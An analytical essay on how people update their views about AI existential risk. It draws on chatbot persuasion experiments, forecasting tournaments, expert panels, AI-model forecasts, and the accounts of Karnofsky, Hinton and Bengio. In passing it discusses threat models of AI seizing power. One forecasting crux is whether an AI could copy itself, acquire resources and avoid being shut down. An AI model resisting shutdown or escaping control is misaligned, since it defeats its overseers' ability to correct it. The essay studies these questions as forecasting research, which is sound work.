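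This doesn't mean that lies persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell a little and it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones after controlling for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model asked to produce 25 facts runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

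The experiments show that a case can become more convincing while its statements become less reliable. They can't show whether people moved towards the truth, because most of these political positions have no agreed right answer.

*Just the Facts* gives some reason to doubt that the number of claims matters everywhere. In the version with short replies, the chatbot made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, this should have made it about 2.5 points less persuasive. Instead, it did 2.7 points better than the standard version, with a margin of error from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better. The two projects measured different things with different models, but perhaps a person with one particular reason for a belief needs one good answer to it more than many facts.

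Persuasion also depends on the skill of whoever is arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Someone who loses an argument to such a system has learned that it argues well, but perhaps not much about whether its position is true.

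### A short lesson in open-mindedness

Another approach is to train the listener. *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments that Mikey Biddlestone and colleagues published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. They gave some participants a page of text about actively open-minded thinking, then tested everyone on real and fake news headlines. The text warned of five mistakes, such as looking only for supporting evidence and feeling that one understands one's own position until asked to explain it. It also said that 80% of people surveyed agreed that they should look for more information on both sides.

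The first experiment had 462 participants, all Americans recruited through Reddit, and the second had 464. In both, participants who read the text scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. In the first, they were also less willing to share the fake ones.

A warning about misinformation can easily make people suspicious of everything. Suppose a test has ten real headlines and ten fake ones. If a reader becomes more suspicious and rejects two more of each, her total score won't change, because the extra fakes she catches are offset by the true stories she wrongly rejects. In the second experiment, overall accuracy rose along with the detection of fakes, so suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the result. Biddlestone's text also told readers that open-mindedness doesn't require them to be sceptical of everything.

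It is less certain that open-mindedness caused the improvement. The paper's title says that the message "indirectly improves" discernment, and in the statistical models the rise in AOT scores accounts for most of the benefit. But people who have just read a page praising open-minded thinking know which answers on an AOT questionnaire look good, and the page may also have made them read the headlines more carefully. Mendonça and Gonçalves-Sá (2026), in *Improving Misinformation Discernment through Training In Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Overconfidence Reduction*, still describe causal evidence in this area as lacking and propose a training experiment to supply it. The test also used headlines, so it is weak evidence of how readers would handle a long, skilful argument.

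### Arguments about AI risk

The case for AI risk is much harder to study this way, because no fact-checker can say which side is right. Researchers can still measure whether people change their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

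Before and after reading, the participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." They became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that this is because experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a tool that people control or an agent that they might not control. That may be right, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a study that small could miss an effect that matters. The readings also took less than five minutes, and one participant complained of a text, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A longer argument with more support might have been more persuasive to that person.

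A public audience changed its views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book event that featured a talk on the subject and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if advanced AI develops unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well tended to change their views less.

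There was no control group, and people who spend an evening hearing about existential risk aren't typical of the public. Some may have wanted to please the speakers. The change may also have faded, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Even if all 20 points were genuine and lasting, they would show only that the event was convincing, not whether its conclusion was correct.

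### What "I was persuaded" is worth

The experiment that tested arguments for both sides allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. True and false arguments moved people by about the same amount on average, so a small shift has a ratio of about 1. A shift of 40 points or more was more informative. It occurred in 16% of the people who heard the side that was usually true and 7% of those who heard the side that was usually false, a ratio of about 2.3. That would raise a credence from 1% to 2.3%, or from 50% to 70%.

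The participants changed their minds by more than this justifies. Someone whose belief rises from 55% to 69%, the average result of hearing the case for a conspiracy, has multiplied her odds by 1.8 because of an experience that was about equally common on both sides. Someone whose belief drops from 55% to 15% has divided her odds by about 7, but moving that far justifies dividing them by only 2.3. She may have better grounds if she checked some of the chatbot's claims, but few people could check much during such a conversation.

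These ratios depend on how the experiment worked. It randomly assigned each person to hear one side, and both sides had equally capable advocates. Outside the laboratory, one side may have more money, better writers or more people who care. The true conclusion was also usually the conventional one, that there was no conspiracy. True claims that sound outlandish, such as the case for AI risk if it is correct, may be harder to argue for. On the other hand, an author whose reputation depends on accuracy is more like the model that had to tell the truth, which was more than twice as persuasive against conspiracy theories as for them.

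Experts might do much better than these participants. They can recognise an invented statistic, tell what an advocate has left out, and spend a month on an argument. Most have also already heard the standard arguments, so an argument that moves them is more likely to contain something new. In the earlier hypothetical example, the expert's ratio was about six times the amateur's.

But that advantage depends on knowing the subject of the argument, and Carlsmith's report is only partly about machine learning. Most of Field's participants hadn't studied the argument itself. All of them worked or had trained in machine learning, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

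## Forecasters on AI risk: what debate changed and what events changed

The machine-learning researchers Field studied spent less than five minutes with a text about AI risk, so it isn't surprising that few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has had people argue about the subject for months, with prizes for useful explanations. It has also collected forecasts about AI since 2022, a period in which AI improved much faster than most forecasters expected. Its studies give some idea of how much debate and events each change people's estimates.

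### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine of them were superforecasters, people whose predictions about world events over a year or two had proved unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. (Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but in the same summary 88 superforecasters answer the questions on AI.)

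Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People first made forecasts alone. Then superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their estimates at every stage and had to explain them, writing about five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

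One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. These are the median answers.

| | Before any discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

Both groups became less worried. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts, but the gap still shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6 because the experts' estimate fell by more. The experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters may have persuaded some experts, but Karger says the news could also explain the change, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

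Even the experts' fall from 6% to 3% is hard to interpret. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Only 29 AI experts gave a final estimate for extinction, so a few departures would have been enough to move the median. Karger thinks the final numbers are still representative, but agrees the dropouts are a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds.

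The quality of the debate varied. Karger remembers experts who said they had based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century. A superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would go no further. On other questions, participants revised their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had forgotten. One participant commented under the announcement that he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. Another often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten nearly everything that wasn't in his notes. The tournament may therefore be better evidence about online comment threads than about argument.

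Some of the disagreement was about whether very advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that by 2070 cheap AI could do any work that people do. The superforecasters who answered went from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement would have remained even if the two groups had agreed on that date.

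Much of the rest concerned whether even a dangerous AI could kill everyone. Hadshar reports that some teams thought this would be too difficult logistically, since millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, or try many times and need to succeed only once.

These differences had less effect on what people wanted to do. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various existential risks, each group gave the largest share to AI.

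### Rewarding a forecast about 2100

Forecasters usually have a reason to be careful because somebody will eventually score them. But a prize can't reward a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect it, and a prize payable in 2100 wouldn't motivate many people. The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions with answers by 2024 or 2030. For later questions, they asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say and rewarded those who came closest, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

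Karger supports this with an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked 1,500 members of the public questions that would soon have answers. Those who had to predict the superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. This is weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried about AI, because that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community that has discussed forecasts a lot, so they may simply know what their friends think, which wouldn't make them right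 about AI.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute suggested in the comments that this probably affected the tournament much less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed a view. That seems likely, but even a far weaker effect could account for the difference between estimates of 0.38% and 0.04%.

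### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

When the institute published the results, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them. The institute had already run a study, dealing only with AI, that partly addresses his objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed.

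The sceptical side consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had given very low estimates in the tournament. The concerned side consisted of eleven experts recommended as thoughtful debaters by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both sides read background material, wrote to one another, talked on video calls and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

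The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse after which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year (it is now around a hundred times that). The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

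Even that change wasn't all due to debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The study had no control group of similar people who didn't debate during the same eight weeks, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed anyway.

The two groups did seem to understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues say that each could summarise the other's arguments well, which is roughly what Brand and colleagues' test of understanding requires. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's short account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the point that began the concerned group's own summary, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and some of them seem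 unlikely. The omission is important because this point reverses the usual way of multiplying Carlsmith's premises. Sceptics think a catastrophe requires a whole chain of steps to happen, while the concerned group thinks this is true of avoiding one.

On an engagement account, people who spend 80 hours on a view they think is almost certainly wrong are remarkably open-minded. Fantl would also ask whether they had found anything wrong with the arguments, and mostly they thought they had. They doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to human extinction, they thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and they expected society to respond to the danger. This makes them more like Ruth, who rejected one of Carlsmith's premises, than like Omar, who accepted them all and didn't change his mind. But they also tended to doubt that arguments with many steps help much in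 predicting the future, and someone who relies on that doubt can reject a conclusion without saying which step is wrong.

Their estimates still look too confident in one respect. If a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group has judged the evidence correctly and that 20% is the right figure, her own estimate should be at least 1% (5% of 20%). To stay at 0.12%, she can give the other side no more than a 0.6% chance of being right, even though its members are well informed and she has just spent weeks failing to persuade them. By the same reasoning, a concerned participant who started at 25% and came to think the sceptics had a one in five chance of being right should end up at about 20%, which was the median.

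The sceptic could reply that this reasoning would let any group that was sure enough of disaster sway her. She would be right to give almost no weight to a sect that had picked a date for the end of the world, but it is harder to justify giving so little weight to opponents whose arguments she has studied and can summarise.

Other adversarial collaborations haven't produced many conversions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars asked said such a project had changed their own beliefs or their opponent's, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group thought both theories had improved a little. These scholars could at least run new studies to test their theories, while the participants in the AI project had nothing comparable.

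### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. An ideal crux would work like the sign in Katja Grace's example of two passengers on a boat. They agree that a waterfall ahead would have a 10% chance of killing them, but one is 80% sure there is a waterfall and the other only 10% sure, so they put their chances of dying at 8% and 1%. If there is no waterfall, a sign further on will say so. When they reach that point, both will put their chance of dying at 0% if they see the sign and 10% if they don't.

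Rosenberg and colleagues found no crux that came close to settling the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

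That average is a little misleading, because it depends on what people expect to happen. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If there is no such finding by 2030, their estimate should drop only to about 0.09%, by conservation of expected evidence.

The sceptics could therefore do little to close the gap in percentage points, whatever happened. Most of the narrowing would have to come from the concerned side, whose members said they would worry less if several more years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. If METR did find them, both sides would worry more and the gap might widen, although the sceptics would have changed their minds proportionally the most.

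The institute remarks that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would largely settle the matter, because if one existed they would already disagree less. The two passengers are an exception, since they disagree by a factor of eight and the sign will settle it. The search does suggest that these forecasters disagreed about many things at once, or about things that nobody will observe by 2030.

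The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, and whether research on it was succeeding. They would also have changed their estimates a good deal if major powers went to war for a year or more, perhaps because governments at war would rush to develop AI. The sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and in real cases of AI systems seeking power and doing harm. They generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said demonstrations would move them. Neither side expected to learn much from progress in most AI abilities or from AI's effects on the economy in the next few years.

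Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people trust their peers to have noticed something new. Relying on peers this way is reasonable for any one person, but if everyone in a group is waiting for the others, evidence could accumulate for some time before anyone changes their mind.

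### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. For the next thousand years, they considered a wider range of disasters that included AI halving the population or making most people's lives miserable. The median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Counting milder disasters must explain some of this agreement, but the longer period clearly mattered too. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this 90% and the concerned group 88%). The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

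The sceptics weren't confident that AI would be safe. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." They mostly thought that the world changes slowly and that there would be a long time to deal with the problem. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Unexpectedly fast progress should cast the most doubt on the sceptics' date of 2450.

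### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on those questions and found that everyone had underestimated AI. This table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
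|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results aren't independent, since they all depend on how fast language models improved in the same three years. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts' picture of AI progress by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1.

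Experts' success in forecasting AI doesn't show that they are better at forecasting technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to believe in it.

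Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, though the median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate.

Short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, although the institute had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero. Karger had expected something like this in 2024. People who disagreed strongly about extinction had given surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years, so the results could do little to distinguish them. He compared the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve. The next large group of questions can be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial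 general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Eighteen months of surprises

In 2025 the institute began regular surveys of a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute also asks members of the public the same questions. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, one of the panelists, published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own predictions and other people's.

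He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

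The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

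Forecasters did better on the economy. Most had expected no large effects on employment or total output by now, and there haven't been any. Todd also picked the measures himself, and benchmarks and company revenues may have grown faster than other things he could have measured. But only a very odd choice of measures would make the mathematics results look like hype.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on the kind of curve AI was following, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Carlsmith recommended this remedy to people who can see which way they will be surprised.

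All of this is evidence about how soon AI will become capable, which is the subject of Carlsmith's first premise. It is much weaker evidence about whether capable systems will seek power in unintended ways. Someone who had always accepted the first premise but rejected a later one could watch AI solve a Millennium problem without becoming more worried about extinction.

### The panel's estimates in 2026

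*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares two sets of forecasts, from the summer of 2025 and about nine months later, of how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The forecasters used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

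| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who had expected less impact than the experts, changed their forecasts the most, and the gap between the two groups fell by about half in nine months without an organised debate. This can't be fairly compared with the tournament, where months of argument had no such effect, because the tournament was about extinction and this question is about impact, which can be good. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

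Most people's answers also changed fairly little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The cause of the changes is uncertain, because no control group could live through the same nine months without AI advancing. The panelists may have been responding to new AI systems, the mood around them or the institute's own published results.

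On some questions, though, the superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group. Assuming most of the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert said 62%.

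That survey also asked the experts about a catastrophe in which AI led to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and for one where it progresses so rapidly that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The last column gives their estimates without either assumption.

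| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

An expert with exactly these estimates should double her figure for 2100 if she learns that progress will be rapid, and cut it by more than half if she learns that it will be slow. So the speed of progress matters more to these experts than most measures of it did to the participants in 2023, although the rapid scenario is a much bigger change than a good score on a benchmark. Many panelists thought rapid progress would be dangerous because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into acting before a tenth of humanity died.

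In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with the 5% in the last column. The later figure is probably lower because the institute asked different people, since four years of faster progress than they expected is unlikely to have reassured the experts. Only 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and about 42% of all the tournament's experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The choice of experts may therefore have affected the estimate more than anything that happened in between.

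### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the project's page, explains that every week each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, so the estimates can follow the news. The project launched with four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and the published figure is their median.

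*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The human experts on the panel had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Under the assumption that AI would improve faster than expected over the next six months, their estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

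This isn't a very independent opinion, though a worried reader might welcome it as one because the models have no reputation to protect. The models learned from human writing about AI catastrophe, most of it by worried people, and they can find the panel's published estimates when they search.

The institute takes the models seriously mainly because in July 2026 one of them equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. That is good evidence of the model's accuracy on questions whose answers arrive soon enough to score. But in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so the model's success on them is little reason to prefer its 6% to the experts' 2%. The smaller disasters that the panel also forecasts could provide a better test. Its median expert and median superforecaster both think that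 if AI causes one of those by 2050, there is an even chance it will do so by 2035.

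## People who changed their minds about AI risk, and what they say moved them

Some people who changed their minds about AI risk have explained why at length. They usually cite an argument, a new observation or the influence of people they trust.

Four cases are especially well documented. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later ran Open Philanthropy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio pioneered deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. All four had known the basic argument for years before they changed their minds.

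| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Main cause, by their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2012: the case is weak, and experts probably have answers to it | 2015: the risk is real and hardly anyone studies it | Observation: how AI researchers reacted to the argument |
| Hinton | 2015: no human-level AI before 2070 | 2023: AI may outsmart people in 5 to 20 years and threaten them | Observation: progress in AI |
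| Bengio | 2019: a worry for the distant future | 2023: human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, perhaps with catastrophic results | Observation: ChatGPT and GPT-4, then arguments about control |
| Christiano | Before 2026: AI will advance fairly gradually and people will make it safe | September 2026: a 4% risk of losing control within a year | Observation: faster progress and recent incidents |

### Karnofsky's missing experts

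Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from people who admired the Singularity Institute, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He could see the logic but felt unqualified to judge it. It mattered most to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. In GiveWell (2010), a short blog post, he advised against donating to the Institute but said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

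Two years later Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique on LessWrong. The Institute hoped to design an AI with provably friendly goals, but he thought that switching one on would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 experts had checked the proof, because nobody could have tested the theory first. He also accused the Institute of ignoring the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it. A tool has no reason to trick its user, and he expected advanced AI to be a tool by default. He doubted that AI would suddenly become superhuman, and if it didn't, the Institute's theory would probably be irrelevant. He offered to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words, and said that better endorsements might also change his mind.

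Endorsements mattered more to Karnofsky than replies did. He announced his change of mind in September 2016, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and gave the full account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in AI risk, or were afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

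Then Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as the Institute, only more carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw didn't convince him, and none of the researchers raised his own objection about tools. He had assumed that strong counterarguments existed, but a conference in early 2015 persuaded him that they didn't.

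Karnofsky was moved by seeing how experts responded to an argument he already knew. This was a fair test, because he had predicted their response and been wrong, but it showed only that they had no ready rebuttal, not that the argument was right. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for results, and came to think that it might make agents easier to build than tools. That view has held up well, as companies now routinely train agents this way.

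He calls his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor. But one of his housemates, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and few people could say accurately how much a housemate had influenced them.

Karnofsky took about eight years to change his mind, and he doesn't think stubbornness or misunderstanding explains the delay. The record mostly supports him. He talked to the Institute's supporters at length, read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays and published his objections where the people best able to answer them would see them. If open-mindedness means engaging with opposing arguments, he was open-minded throughout. His mistake was to rely for years on counterarguments he had never heard. In 2008 he could have asked some AI researchers for them. A tiny charity evaluator had more important work to do, but without asking, he had less reason to be confident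 that good counterarguments existed.

Karnofsky concluded that he should be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an argument. Scott Alexander drew nearly the opposite lesson from reading Velikovsky on ancient history. Both can be right, because archaeologists had studied the Bronze Age, while Karnofsky found no academic field devoted to AI risk.

### What ChatGPT changed for Hinton and Bengio

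The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes Hinton talking to Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When the reporter asked whether people could control it, he said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted an important part of the case for worry. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

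In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and was worried about AI. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had once thought AI would need up to 50 years to outsmart people, and that five years of rapid progress had cut his estimate to between 5 and 20. He had also long believed that neural networks were inferior to brains, but changed his mind, partly because copies of an AI can share what they learn. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing them to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Anyone could have made that argument decades earlier, since computers have always been able to copy data, but it presumably became more persuasive once chatbots knew far more than any one person.

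Bengio admits that his own history is more awkward. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that he understood the argument intellectually but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which would make it hard to design safety measures in advance.

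When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than dismissive. He had been trying for years to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, and had argued in his papers that some ingredients were missing. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, probably just because its makers had used more computing power and better or more data. If so, existing systems were closer to human-level AI than he had thought. He became 90% confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He read more about AI safety only after revising his forecast, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

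Bengio had met this argument in 2019, but it took an observation to make him act on it. His belief that AI was far off was a decent reason to put off safety research, but a much worse reason to feel that his career was good for humanity, because Russell's argument concerned what would happen when researchers like him succeeded, however long that took. Bengio seems right to call his earlier attitude short-sighted. He had considered Russell's book and, as far as his essay shows, his only answer to it was that AI was far off.

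He suggests that people resist such conclusions because it hurts to think their life's work might be destructive. That may have been true of him in 2019, but fear can also distort judgement. He writes that he thought constantly about his 20-month-old grandchild, and he accepts that biases probably still affect him. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he says he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

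Both memory and journalists can make a change of mind look neater than it was. TIME reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but leaves out the weeks he spent finding fault with it. He complains that a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes a remark Bengio made in April 2023, which is better evidence because he was still changing his mind at the time. He said that progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and that a year earlier he probably wouldn't have signed a letter calling for a pause. This agrees with his later essay about what moved him. There is no similar check on what he says he felt in 2019.

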